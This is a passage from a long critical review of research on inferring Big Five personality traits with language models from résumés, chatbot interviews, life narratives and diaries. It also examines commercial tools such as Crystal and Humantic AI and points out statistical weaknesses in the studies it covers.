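One week into the audit, Humantic AI realised what the researchers were doing and offered to collaborate. To stay independent, the researchers declined, giving up possible access to the company's data and models. Neither Humantic AI nor Crystal appears to have published a reply to the findings.

Both companies have since changed what they sell, though there is no evidence that the audit was the reason. Crystal used to offer recruiters "one-click DISC predictions" for finding candidates. It now has candidates complete an assessment through its *Hiring dashboard*, which uses the results to suggest interview questions "without reducing candidates to a score".

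Crystal still sells personality predictions for other purposes. Its *Personality API* supplies them to AI agents that write to customers and job candidates. Crystal reports that its profiles beat those from four leading language models in a blind comparison using 100 people in August 2026. But all the systems received the same personality scores, so the comparison tested how well they described those scores, not how accurately they could infer personality.

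Humantic AI has concentrated on sales and now promotes profiles of potential buyers to technology sales teams. Product Hunt's *Humantic AI* dates the company's product for recruiters to August 2021 and a research tool for salespeople to December 2025. A wrong score matters less in sales, where it might lead to an awkward email but won't deprive anyone of a job. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit on either company's current system, although the code and anonymised data are public.

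### Three language models and 72 résumés

In *The Unbearable Darkness Of Being (In The Job Market)*, Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan (2026) compared personality labels inferred from résumés with questionnaire scores, which the audit did not do, but they tested general-purpose language models instead of commercial services. They collected résumés from 72 students at a large US university, who also took a 30-item version of the BFI-2. The researchers removed personal details from the résumés, then had three small language models label each student "high" or "low" on each trait. The correct label was "high" if the student scored above the group's median on the questionnaire.

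A fourth model, from DeepSeek, then rewrote each résumé to suit an advertisement for a job the student wanted, and the three models labelled the new versions. The table shows how often the labels were correct before and after rewriting.

| Trait | gpt-oss-20B | GritLM-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 58%, then 59% | 57%, then 54% | 61%, then 62% |
| Conscientiousness | 53%, then 54% | 54%, then 54% | 49%, then 56% |
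| Extraversion | 63%, then 44% | 50%, then 47% | 46%, then 56% |
| Agreeableness | 51%, then 56% | 50%, then 51% | 49%, then 52% |
| Neuroticism | 47%, then 48% | 54%, then 45% | 44%, then 48% |

With 72 people, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so most of these results are indistinguishable from guessing. The best result on the original résumés, 63% for extraversion, could be real, but one result that high among 15 could easily be due to chance. The 61% for openness says little about Llama's accuracy, because about 61% of the students counted as high on openness and Llama gave that label to 70 of the 72.

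The models mostly gave everyone the same flattering description. The gpt-oss model labelled all 72 students high on conscientiousness and low on neuroticism, and GritLM labelled all of them high on agreeableness. This isn't surprising, since résumés are supposed to make a good impression.

Koizumi and colleagues also conclude that the models disagreed with one another, because their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was no better than chance. The bigger problem is that the models barely distinguished between people. Kappa can be near zero even when raters agree about almost everyone, if they give nearly everyone the same label. On neuroticism, gpt-oss and Llama agreed about at least 70 of the 72 students.

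The test was also somewhat unfair to the models. The median conscientiousness score was 3.83 out of 5, so a student who scored 3.7 counted as "low" despite being well above the middle of the scale. The models had no access to this cut-off. Asking for a score from 1 to 100 and calculating a correlation would have shown whether they could rank the students.

The models are also much smaller than the best ones available in 2026. Koizumi and colleagues used small models to avoid sending résumés to outside companies, and they argue that such models often match large ones in other fields. Results from other fields are weak evidence about inferring personality, and a current leading model might do better.

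Résumés may contain more information than these models found. Koizumi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Grunenberg and colleagues, whose model, trained on résumés and short written answers from real applicants, was moderately accurate. PsyPost's *AI is surprisingly good at predicting narcissism based on LinkedIn profiles* reports a more positive result for narcissism. That trait may be easier to detect on LinkedIn because people go there to promote themselves.

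### How much personality survives machine editing

Accuracy averaged 52% across all 15 combinations of model and trait, both before and after DeepSeek rewrote the résumés. The original labels were barely better than guesses, so rewriting the résumés could hardly make them less accurate.

Depending on the model, between 31% and 39% of students got a different extraversion label, usually changing from "high" to "low". GritLM changed its neuroticism label for 52% of students.

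Rewriting may not have caused all of these changes. Koizumi and colleagues used a setting that makes the models' answers partly random, and they don't report running the same résumé twice. Rhea and colleagues ran such a check by submitting identical résumés back to back. Without that check, we can't tell how much of the 52% comes from GritLM's ordinary inconsistency.

Some of the "original" résumés had probably already been written or edited with a language model. Of the 72 students, 28 said they had used AI for a full résumé, and only 15 said they had never used it for job applications. Humantic AI describes ghostwriting as a problem with a "small no. of profiles", which is doubtful now that people can have a language model write their profile for almost nothing.

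Studies of texts that contain more information about their authors better show what editing removes. *Secret Keepers (2024)* found that text predicted authors' traits only slightly less well when language models were involved in the writing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity (2025)* also found that rewriting made traits harder to predict. Both found changes in some of the word patterns that psychologists associate with personal traits.

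One likely reason for the partial survival is that editing changes style more than subject matter. Someone who writes about going to three parties in a week will probably still mention the parties in a polished version, but may cut the swearing, the exclamation marks and some uses of "I". Methods that rely on topics should therefore work better on edited text than methods that count pronouns or emotion words. A heavier rewrite, such as tailoring a résumé to a job advertisement, can change the content too.

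Editing causes a further problem when only some applicants use it. Suppose a text score has a correlation of 0.33 with conscientiousness, and editing raises the score by one standard deviation. If half of the applicants edit their text, and their choice has nothing to do with their personality, the variance of the scores rises from 1 to 1.25. The correlation falls only to

0.33 / √1.25 = 0.30

Editing could change an individual applicant's score considerably, even if a researcher might consider that a minor loss. In a hypothetical case, an applicant who would have scored at the 50th percentile among unedited texts scores at the 84th after editing, without having become any more conscientious. An auditor could look for this effect by submitting edited and unedited versions of the same résumés and applying both of Rhea and colleagues' tests.

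## Interview questions and writing prompts designed to reveal a trait

People write emails and résumés for their own purposes, so whether these reveal a given trait is largely luck. A researcher can instead ask questions likely to bring out the trait and score the answers. IBM's service failed on three-minute videos made in response to an open prompt, and better questions might have helped.

But asking questions also raises the standard the scores have to meet. Someone who agrees to answer a chatbot could just as easily fill in a questionnaire in a few minutes. The answers are therefore worth scoring mainly if they are harder to fake than a questionnaire, or if they predict something the questionnaire misses.

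### Half an hour with a chatbot

Fan, Sun and colleagues tested a chatbot made by the company Juji on 1,444 undergraduates at a US university (*How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?*, 2023). Fan had heard about the chatbot from a college friend who co-founded Juji after working at IBM. In a podcast on Auburn University's *How well can an AI chatbot measure your personality?*, Fan recalls asking his friend what evidence there was that the scores measured personality, and being told "Not much."

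Each student chatted for 20 to 30 minutes and took the IPIP-300, a 300-item questionnaire. The researchers trained a model on over a thousand students to predict questionnaire scores from features of their language, then tested it on others. For 407 students, they also obtained grades from the university and asked peers to rate how well the student had adjusted to college. Another 61 people provided data for a retest.

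In the test sample, the chatbot's scores correlated 0.48 on average with the questionnaire's. At that correlation, 66 people in 100 fall on the same side of the median by both measures. Park and colleagues' Facebook models averaged 0.38, but some of their users had answered as few as 20 questionnaire items. The chatbot's scores were acceptably reliable, and their factor structure was comparable to the questionnaire's.

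The scores were worse at separating traits. Scores for different traits correlated 0.35 with each other on average, not far below the 0.48 correlation between scores for the same trait measured by different methods.

The chatbot's scores also had low criterion validity, according to the paper's abstract. This is hard to reconcile with the university's announcement that the chatbot infers personality "as well as or better than" self-report questionnaires. In some analyses, however, the scores improved on predictions from the questionnaire alone. Sylvara, Wang and colleagues report in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* that the improvement for academic performance held even after accounting for scores on the ACT, a college admission test.

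A model trained to imitate a questionnaire can still add information to it, possibly because the written answers also reflect things the questionnaire doesn't measure, such as how well a student writes or how much effort they put in. This information could easily help predict grades without making the score a better measure of personality. Controlling for ACT scores removes some of the influence of ability, but probably little of the influence of effort.

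Lubag (2024) points out in *Understanding ourselves through AI* that the chatbot's default questions were not designed to probe personality traits. The study therefore can't show how much targeted questions would help.

### Targeted prompts and fine-tuned models

In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) used a large sample of written answers to compare generic prompts with prompts designed to bring out a particular trait. They also compared several ways of scoring the answers, from zero-shot scoring by a language model to scoring by a model they had fine-tuned. Fine-tuning means adjusting a model's internal weights using examples with known scores, which in this study were people's self-reports.

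The targeted prompts worked better, and Chawota and colleagues traced the reason by counting "narrative units", the pieces of an answer that carry information about the trait. Targeted prompts produced more of these units, and answers with more units led to scores that agreed better with self-reports. For instance, it would be hard to write about a missed deadline without revealing something about conscientiousness, whereas a general self-description might cover family and a hometown.

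Every scoring method showed some validity, but agreement with self-reports rose as the methods became more sophisticated and more closely fitted to the task. It was lowest for zero-shot scoring and highest for the fine-tuned models. A fine-tuned model can learn how people who rate themselves as, say, disorganised answer this particular question, while a zero-shot model has to rely on general ideas about how such people talk.

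Chawota and colleagues obtained an average correlation of 0.83 by training models on direct evaluations of the answers themselves. A reader could easily mistake this figure for agreement with self-reports, because the abstract ranks the scoring methods by that agreement without giving a correlation for it.

A model's scores can match a human rater's closely and still differ from the writer's questionnaire results. Suppose a woman who considers herself disorganised writes about the one project she planned well. A rater will give the answer a high score for conscientiousness, and so will a good model, because both are scoring the same words. Both scores will conflict with her view of herself. A correlation of 0.83 shows that a program can score answers much as a human rater does, but how closely its scores match a questionnaire depends on how much the answers reveal about the writer.

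Sylvara and colleagues compared a language model's scores of employment interviews with both human raters' scores and self-reports. The model's scores correlated 0.68 with the raters' scores in one sample and 0.73 in the other. Its correlations with self-reports averaged only 0.20 and 0.22. The raters' own correlations with self-reports averaged 0.23 and 0.17, so a program that copied their scores perfectly would have done no better.

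*The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, a dissertation by Li (2026), complicates the advice to write targeted prompts. Models inferred personality traits from chatbot transcripts, and prompts designed to assess vocational interests produced scores with a factor structure about as good as that from targeted prompts. A good factor structure doesn't guarantee agreement with self-reports, where Chawota and colleagues found that targeted prompts did better. But Fan and colleagues' 0.48 also came from untargeted questions, so a long conversation and a large training group can apparently make up for much of the lack of targeting.

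### Fifteen questions for a job interview

Sylvara and colleagues wanted questions that an employer could reasonably ask. They adapted an interview that two of them had used in an earlier study in Switzerland, with 15 questions about past behaviour at work, three for each trait. Juji's chatbot put the questions to 130 US students and 88 working adults, who typed their answers. Both groups also took the BFI-2, which the researchers reworded for the working adults so that every item referred to work.

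Three trained people rated each answer from 1 to 5, using descriptions of what an answer at each level looks like. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, rated the answers using the same descriptions, without any training examples. The table shows how these ratings, and the interviewers' ratings of 203 people in the original Swiss interviews, correlated with self-reports.

| Trait | Swiss interviews, human raters | Students, human raters | Working adults, human raters | Students, Llama | Working adults, Llama |
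|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Extraversion | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Agreeableness | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The margins of error are about ±0.17 for the students and ±0.21 for the working adults, so the differences between Llama and the human raters are mostly noise. Llama rated the answers about as well as trained people did. A better model might do somewhat better, but accuracy is probably limited mostly by how much the answers reveal.

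Sylvara and colleagues blame short answers. People typed an average of 48 words per question to the chatbot, whereas the Swiss interviewees had spoken 166. The chatbot did not encourage longer answers, because the researchers had set it to repeat a question when someone asked for clarification and never to ask for more detail.

Short answers are a plausible cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The Swiss interviewers could see and hear the people they rated, and spoken answers include filler words. The working adults also wrote slightly more than the students (a total of 739 words versus 689), yet the human raters agreed less with the working adults' self-reports than with the students'.

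The questionnaire may partly explain the poor results from the working adults. Their self-rated agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated 0.82, compared with 0.36 among the students. Because every item was about work, the adults may mostly have been rating how good they are as employees. If the questionnaire hardly distinguished the five traits, no interview could match its scores on each of them separately.

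Agreement with the questionnaire averages only 0.19 for the students and 0.15 for the working adults. The researchers' summary figures for average agreement between methods are higher, at 0.40 and 0.43, because half of the comparisons behind them are between two methods that scored the same typed answers.

### Whether the interview adds to the questionnaire

Sylvara and colleagues also tested whether the interview scores improved predictions of six outcomes, including stress, job satisfaction and how often people help their colleagues. They used both Llama's scores and those from a model they had trained on word embeddings to match the human ratings. With five traits, six outcomes, two samples and two kinds of score, they ran 120 tests. About 20 showed a significant improvement over the questionnaire, compared with the six expected by chance, and none of the 20 concerned job performance.

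This is some evidence that interviews add information, though the tests overlap heavily and participants reported all the outcomes themselves. Another weakness is that when the researchers tested the interview score for agreeableness, they controlled for self-rated agreeableness but not for the questionnaire's other four traits.

Helping colleagues shows why this matters. The share of variation that a new score adds to a prediction is

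(a − b × c)² / (1 − c²)

where a is the new score's correlation with the outcome, b is the questionnaire score's correlation with the outcome, and c is the correlation between the two scores. Among the working adults, Llama's agreeableness score correlated 0.30 with helping. Self-rated agreeableness correlated 0.09 with helping and 0.40 with Llama's score, which gives

(0.30 − 0.09 × 0.40)² / (1 − 0.40²) = 0.08

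This matches the published improvement of 8%. But self-rated extraversion was a much better predictor of helping (0.48), and it correlated 0.34 with Llama's agreeableness score. Controlling for extraversion instead gives

(0.30 − 0.48 × 0.34)² / (1 − 0.34²) = 0.02

which would not be significant with 88 people. Most of what Llama's score added was thus already available from another scale of the same questionnaire. The embedding model's agreeableness score holds up better, falling only from 10% to about 7%.

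*Beyond Scales and Essays*, which compared a chatbot interview with questionnaires and short essays, also reports that the chatbot's scores improved predictions of subjective health and perceived job performance beyond both other methods. Judging by their names, these outcomes also depend on people's own opinions. Fan and colleagues' grades and peer ratings are better evidence because they come from someone else.

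### Twenty short conversations

A chatbot based on a language model can ask follow-up questions, which should help when answers are short. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 brief conversations with each participant, four per trait. For conscientiousness, for instance, it asked "What's one important thing you had to get done this week?" Each conversation ended when the model judged that it had enough information or when the participant had sent ten messages. A separate language model, which had not been trained on questionnaire scores, then read all 20 conversations and scored the five traits.

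Participants then took the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. The correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness. These are about twice as high as those from the employment chatbot. They are also close to the average Fan and colleagues reported, but this method didn't need the thousand training cases theirs used.

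However, only 33 people completed the study, a third of the number the researchers had hoped to recruit. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, from 0.29 to 0.77 for extraversion and from 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness. Everyone also had the conversations before answering the questionnaire. They may have answered it with the 20 stories they had just told in mind, which would raise the correlations.

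Matšenas and colleagues describe the two methods as statistically equivalent for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism because the average scores did not differ significantly. As with the scholarship letters, this doesn't show that the right people got high scores, and the sample is too small to rule out real differences.

Participants rated the accuracy of both sets of results at about 4 out of 5. Matšenas and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that people accept the conversational method, but it is weak evidence that the method is accurate. With correlations of 0.38 to 0.58, the two profiles must often have differed noticeably, and people who give both the same high rating are not distinguishing well between them.

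### Life stories

Asking people to tell their life story can produce much longer answers. Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, used interviews with about 1,400 adults aged 55 to 64 from the St. Louis area. Each had told their life story from the age of 18 in four chapters, describing key events and influential people. The transcripts averaged 2,513 words. The participants had also taken the NEO-PI-R, a 240-item questionnaire, for comparison.

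The model works in two steps because the language model RoBERTa can process only about 400 words at a time. Hussain and colleagues cut each transcript into overlapping windows and fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict the speaker's trait scores from a single window. They then froze RoBERTa and used it to turn each window into a list of numbers. A second, smaller network processes these lists in order, weights some windows more than others, and predicts the trait.

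They report R², the share of the variation in questionnaire scores that the predictions explain. If the predictions are well calibrated, their correlation with those scores is the square root of R².

| Trait | R², RoBERTa alone | R², two-step model | Implied correlation of the two-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Extraversion | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
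| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Neuroticism | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

If these results are right, the model would agree with self-reports on every trait better than the peers in Soto and John's study did. On extraversion and neuroticism, it would agree with them almost as well as a second questionnaire does.

There are reasons to wait for a replication. Schreiber and colleagues did not have similar success with life narratives. Also, nearly all of the improvement comes from the second network, which works only with what RoBERTa has already extracted. When Hussain and colleagues replaced the second network with a simpler one, R² for conscientiousness fell from 0.30 to 0.07.

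Some of the printed figures also can't be right. With standardised scores, R² is roughly 1 minus the mean squared error. One of the alternative models has a mean squared error of 1.90 for extraversion, which implies an R² of about −0.9, but the paper gives 0.01. However, the researchers state that no one was in both the training and test groups, which rules out the most obvious explanation for results this good.

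The study is also a better test of answer length than the employment chatbot, because everyone had the same kind of interview. For extraversion, R² was 0.35 for transcripts under 1,500 words and 0.62 for those over 3,500. For conscientiousness, it was about the same (0.24 and 0.23). More text seems to help with some traits much more than others, at least in this model.

### Spoken answers to a picture

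A prompt can also be indirect. Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, showed a picture full of numbered characters to 374 people at workplace training sessions. (These are psychologists in Beijing, not the Yang and Li who wrote IBM's needs survey.) Participants said aloud which character was most like them at work, with family and with friends, and which characters they liked most and least, and explained each choice. They had taken the BFI-2 about a day earlier.

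Yang and Li scored the same transcripts in several ways. They trained one model on LIWC word categories and another on embeddings. They asked two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2, to rate each trait directly. They also had each language model extract cues from the answers, such as whether a remark described the speaker's own behaviour or an ideal. A further model, trained on questionnaire scores, turned these cues into trait scores. The table gives the correlations with self-report.

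| Trait | Word categories | Embeddings | GPT-5.4, direct | DeepSeek, direct | GPT-5.4, cues and training | DeepSeek, cues and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Agreeableness | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
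| Neuroticism | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The approach succeeded only for extraversion. Most of the questions involved placing oneself in a social scene, and the language models needed no training to interpret the answers. Direct scoring was close to useless for the other traits, even with a far newer model than Llama 3.1.

Training helped most with conscientiousness, raising DeepSeek's correlation from 0.04 to 0.29. This fits Chawota and colleagues' finding that zero-shot scoring does worst. Sylvara and colleagues cite a similar pattern in *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?*, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat trained models on extraversion but not on conscientiousness. People probably share a fairly accurate idea of how extraverts talk, and language models have picked it up. Signs of conscientiousness may be less obvious, so a model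 has to learn them from data.

In the employment interviews, however, Llama's zero-shot scores agreed with self-reports better than the trained embedding model's scores did, which averaged only 0.14 for the students and 0.04 for the working adults. Sylvara and colleagues had trained that model on human ratings of about 420 people, not self-reports, while Llama was given the rating instructions.

Yang and Li acknowledge they can't tell how much of their improvement came from organising the cues and how much from training. They could have separated the two effects by training a model on the language models' direct ratings of each answer.

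They also warn that direct scoring pulls extreme people towards a socially acceptable middle. On a scale from 1 to 9, the least agreeable participants averaged 2.4 on the questionnaire, but DeepSeek gave them 6.7. An error of 4.3 points sounds like flattery, but most of it would occur with any score that correlated so weakly with the questionnaire. The average prediction that a perfectly calibrated model gives to people with questionnaire score y is

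mean + r² × (y − mean)

The sample's mean of 6.1 and DeepSeek's correlation of 0.18 give a result of 6.0, an error of 3.6 points. DeepSeek added only about 0.7 points to that error. For the most neurotic participants, DeepSeek's average of 4.1 was closer to their questionnaire average of 7.7 than the 3.7 a calibrated model would have given. The main problem is that the scores reflected these traits only weakly, which recalibration wouldn't fix.

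### What the person being assessed can control

A designed prompt shares many features with an ordinary test. People know they are being assessed and can refuse, unlike Twitter users whose posts a marketer scored. Everyone answers the same questions, so an employer doesn't have to compare one applicant's tweets with another's wiki pages. Developers can also train the model on earlier answers to the same questions, which avoids domain shift.

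Interview questions and writing prompts give people back control over the impression they make, but Fan argues that they can't use it well. A questionnaire item such as "Get chores done right away" makes the desirable answer obvious, while someone chatting with a bot doesn't know which features of their language count. Auburn University's *Auburn professor's research shows artificial intelligence chatbot can effectively measure one's personality* (2023) quotes him as having "some confidence" that the method is harder to fake.

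This is an argument rather than a test result. Fan's co-author Tianjun Sun was more cautious and told Medical Xpress (2023) that researchers still needed to find out whether people can fake such scores.

The argument is also weakest for the most effective prompts. Most applicants could guess why an employer is asking about an important task they had to finish, and choose a story in which they finished it early. A model that scores answers against descriptions of good behaviour will give that story a high score, as a human interviewer would. Applicants who type their answers can also ask a language model to write one that sounds conscientious.

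Yang and Li's picture task shows how much the wording of a question matters. Their software labelled between 82% and 91% of answers to each of the three "most like you" questions as direct descriptions of the speaker. When people were asked which character they liked most, it labelled 76% of answers as idealised or saying little about the speaker. No human coder checked these labels. An indirect question may hide its purpose, but it also leads people to talk about who they would like to be.

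*Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* provides the most direct evidence on faking. In the study, 159 job candidates and other professionals from Serbia and Montenegro took ordinary personality tests and answered a chatbot that asked one question for each facet of the Big Five. Social desirability, the tendency to describe oneself in a flattering way, affected the chatbot's scores less than the test scores.

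The chatbot scores' weaker link with social desirability may mean only that they were noisier, since random scores would have no link with it. The scores showed good convergent validity for some traits, notably extraversion and conscientiousness, but not for neuroticism, agreeableness or openness. They also did not significantly predict real-world outcomes. To show resistance to faking, a score would have to lose less of its accuracy than a questionnaire does when people have a reason to impress.

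None of these studies appears to have had the same people answer once for research and once as if applying for a job they wanted. The Swiss interviews come closest, since participants were asked to treat them as a real selection interview. Ratings from these interviews agreed with self-reports better than ratings from the chatbot interviews, where nothing was at stake. But the Swiss participants filled in the questionnaire as part of the same simulation. Anyone who exaggerated in both would have raised the agreement between them, so the higher correlations don't show that the answers were honest.

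## General-purpose language models reading diaries and interviews

The prompts in the previous section had to bring out particular traits, but general-purpose language models can also score a diary or interview that someone recorded for another purpose, without any training on questionnaire scores. Two research groups tested this with the same basic method. One found that the models' scores agreed with self-reports roughly as well as ratings by friends and family usually do, while the other found almost no agreement on most traits.

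### Streams of thought and video diaries

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, reported the better result. They collected recordings from one group that said whatever came to mind and another that kept short daily video diaries. Seven commercial language models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, then scored the Big Five from the words. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the researchers asked the models to answer personality questions as each person would, and the study had just over 160 people across both groups.

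Wright and colleagues report that the language models' ratings agreed with self-reports at least as closely as other people's ratings, repeated ratings in daily life, and models trained for the purpose did in published benchmarks.

With so few people, the margins of error are wide. If a model's scores correlated 0.40 with self-report among 160 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.26, which is typical of word-list methods, to 0.52, which is above the best Facebook models. The interval would be wider within either group alone.

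The study did not test how the models compare with friends or family. The university's announcement acknowledges this, but only after opening with the suggestion that AI may understand people "even better than your close family and friends". Nobody who knew the participants rated them, so the comparison relies on figures from other studies, which vary. In Park and colleagues' study, Facebook friends who answered two questions per trait had an average correlation of 0.32 with self-reports. In Soto and John's, peers who filled in the whole BFI-2 averaged 0.56. A model with a correlation of 0.45 would be well above the first figure but below the second.

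The models' scores also predicted emotions, stress, social behaviour, and whether someone had a mental health diagnosis or had sought treatment. This is more than most of the studies so far have tried to predict, but some of these predictions may not require measuring personality. A person who mentions a therapist has already revealed that they sought treatment. Someone who complains about a deadline in a video diary will probably also report stress that day, so a model that raises their neuroticism score because of the deadline will appear to predict stress. Scoring the diaries from one week and predicting stress in another would be a stricter test.

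### What averaging several models can do

The models differed in accuracy, and Wright and colleagues got the best agreement by averaging the scores from all of them. Averaging helps because each model makes some errors that the others don't, and these partly cancel, which is also why a panel of raters is more accurate than a single rater.

Suppose *k* models each correlate *v* with self-report and *c* with each other. The average of their standardised scores then correlates with self-report at

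*v* / √((1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*) / *k*)

The expression under the main root is the variance of the average. It shrinks when the models' scores differ, because their separate errors cancel, while the part they share with self-report stays the same. In a hypothetical case with *v* = 0.40 and *c* = 0.70, the average of three models correlates 0.45 with self-report, and the average of seven correlates 0.46. A thousand models would only raise this to 0.48, because averaging can't remove the errors that all the models share.

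A customer could easily average several models' scores today by sending the same text to several companies. But averaging amplifies only existing agreement with self-report, so if each model's correlation with self-report is near zero, the averaged score's correlation will be near zero too.

### 518 interviews about stressful lives

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) reported such a result in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*. They used interviews with 555 US adults from five earlier studies of how people cope with stress. The participants included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from an injury or trauma, and first-year college students.

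The interviewer first asked people to list everything they had done the day before, then asked about a difficult situation in their life, how they were coping with it, and recent bad and good experiences. People could talk for up to three minutes on each question, and the transcripts averaged 2,955 words. In the same session, 518 people completed the BFI-10, a ten-item questionnaire with two items per trait.

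Four models read the transcripts and scored each person from 1 to 5 on each trait. The table gives the correlations between these scores and self-report, from the *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025). In the table, Llama is Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek is a version of R1. Both have 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

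| Trait | GPT-4.1-Mini | GPT-5-Mini | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Agreeableness | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| Neuroticism | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

With 518 people, the margin of error is about ±0.09, so these results are much more precise than those of Wright and colleagues. Conscientiousness is the only trait for which every model's estimates agree with the questionnaire scores, and even a correlation of 0.25 puts just 58 people in 100 on the correct side of the median. The extraversion results are the most surprising, because language models have usually estimated that trait well. In Yang and Li's picture task, the correlation for extraversion was about 0.46 without training.

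The models also predicted people's answers to each of the ten items. Correlations between GPT-5-Mini's predictions and the actual answers ranged from −0.13 for "is reserved" to 0.14 for "tends to find fault with others". All four models had slightly negative correlations for "is outgoing, sociable", a trait one might expect to show in an account of someone's day.

The models' errors were large as well. GPT-4.1-Mini had the smallest average error on every trait, but it was off by 1.31 points on conscientiousness and 1.47 on agreeableness. Giving everyone the sample's average score would have produced errors of roughly 1.0 and 0.9, assuming scores follow a bell curve. The models did not have that average, and an employer or therapist using them without a validation sample would not have it either.

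### Models that agree with each other but not with the speaker

Randomness in the models' answers can't explain the poor results. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Mini score 50 of the interviews three times, shuffling the order of the parts. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when every run gives a person the same score, was between 0.81 and 1.00 for the five traits. That is as high as the reliability of a good questionnaire.

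Different models also agreed fairly well, with intraclass correlations among three of them ranging from 0.54 for extraversion to 0.76 for neuroticism. Yet their neuroticism scores were unrelated to the speakers' self-reports. Averaging the three models' scores would have given a correlation with self-reports of about −0.03 for neuroticism. For conscientiousness, the correlation would have been about 0.23, slightly below that of GPT-4.1-Mini alone.

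Competing products may agree because they learned from similar text and based their ratings on the same sentence. A buyer could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy, and an applicant whom three products all rate as anxious will have trouble convincing anyone otherwise.

Zhu and colleagues think the models scored temporary states as lasting traits. In their example, a student described a week of sorority recruitment, full of group events and new friends. GPT-5-Mini rated her extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, although she had rated it at 2.0. The model's explanation cited her "frequent socializing" and her excitement when the sorority accepted her. The score was high even though the explanation included a caveat that recruitment week strongly shapes behaviour.

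The agreement on neuroticism fits this explanation. The interviewers asked people about their hardships, and someone living with multiple sclerosis will have more distressing things to report than someone settling into college, regardless of who is more anxious by nature. All the models can detect the distress in the transcript, but it often comes from the illness.

Diaries have an advantage because good and bad days average out. If one day's circumstances affected a text score as much as the trait does, a score from one day would correlate at most √(1/2), or 0.71, with the trait, even with no other errors. A score from seven unrelated days could reach √(7/8), or 0.94. (This example is also hypothetical.) But repetition can't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because Wright and colleagues also got good results from the streams of thought, which were longer recordings rather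 than daily entries.

### Which explanations survive

The two studies used the same basic method but differed in nearly everything else, so comparing them directly can't show which difference mattered. Other comparisons, mostly within the Zhu group's own data, help narrow it down.

The short questionnaire measures each trait poorly because it uses only two items for each. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of the same 518 people, reports alphas from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. If a text score correlated 0.40 with a questionnaire whose reliability was 0.87, it should correlate about 0.28 with the two-item openness scale and 0.36 with the conscientiousness scale. The short questionnaire therefore lowered the correlations somewhat, but it can't have reduced a correlation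 of 0.40 to zero.

When Zhu and colleagues cut the transcripts to about 100 words, most of GPT-4.1-Mini's correlations were below 0.06. At 1,000 words, they rose to 0.21 for conscientiousness and 0.22 for agreeableness. Using the full transcript did not raise them further in that test. Wright and colleagues describe their own texts as brief, so a shortage of text probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies.

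According to the benchmark paper, the researchers removed punctuation and common English words, using a standard list that includes "not". This would turn "I was not nervous" into "nervous". It is unclear to what extent the models saw text altered this way. An earlier version, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), doesn't mention removing common words, and GPT-5 mini's comments on the sorority student quote whole phrases. Word removal doesn't explain the low correlations, because GPT-5 mini's were about the same in the follow-up, between −0.09 and 0.16, when it read the transcripts in conversational form with the interviewer's questions included.

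Zhu and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in steps before answering. They asked it to summarise the emotional tone, find cues for each trait and justify its scores. This made little difference for GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini. Llama's correlation for conscientiousness fell from 0.22 to −0.02, yet its average error also fell, from 1.41 to 1.02, because it now gave most people moderate scores.

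That change made one of the published measures useless. Zhu and colleagues sorted scores into low, moderate and high, and counted how often the model was at most one category off. With chain-of-thought prompting, Llama scored 100% on three traits. A program that answers "moderate" every time would also score 100%, since moderate is next to both of the other categories.

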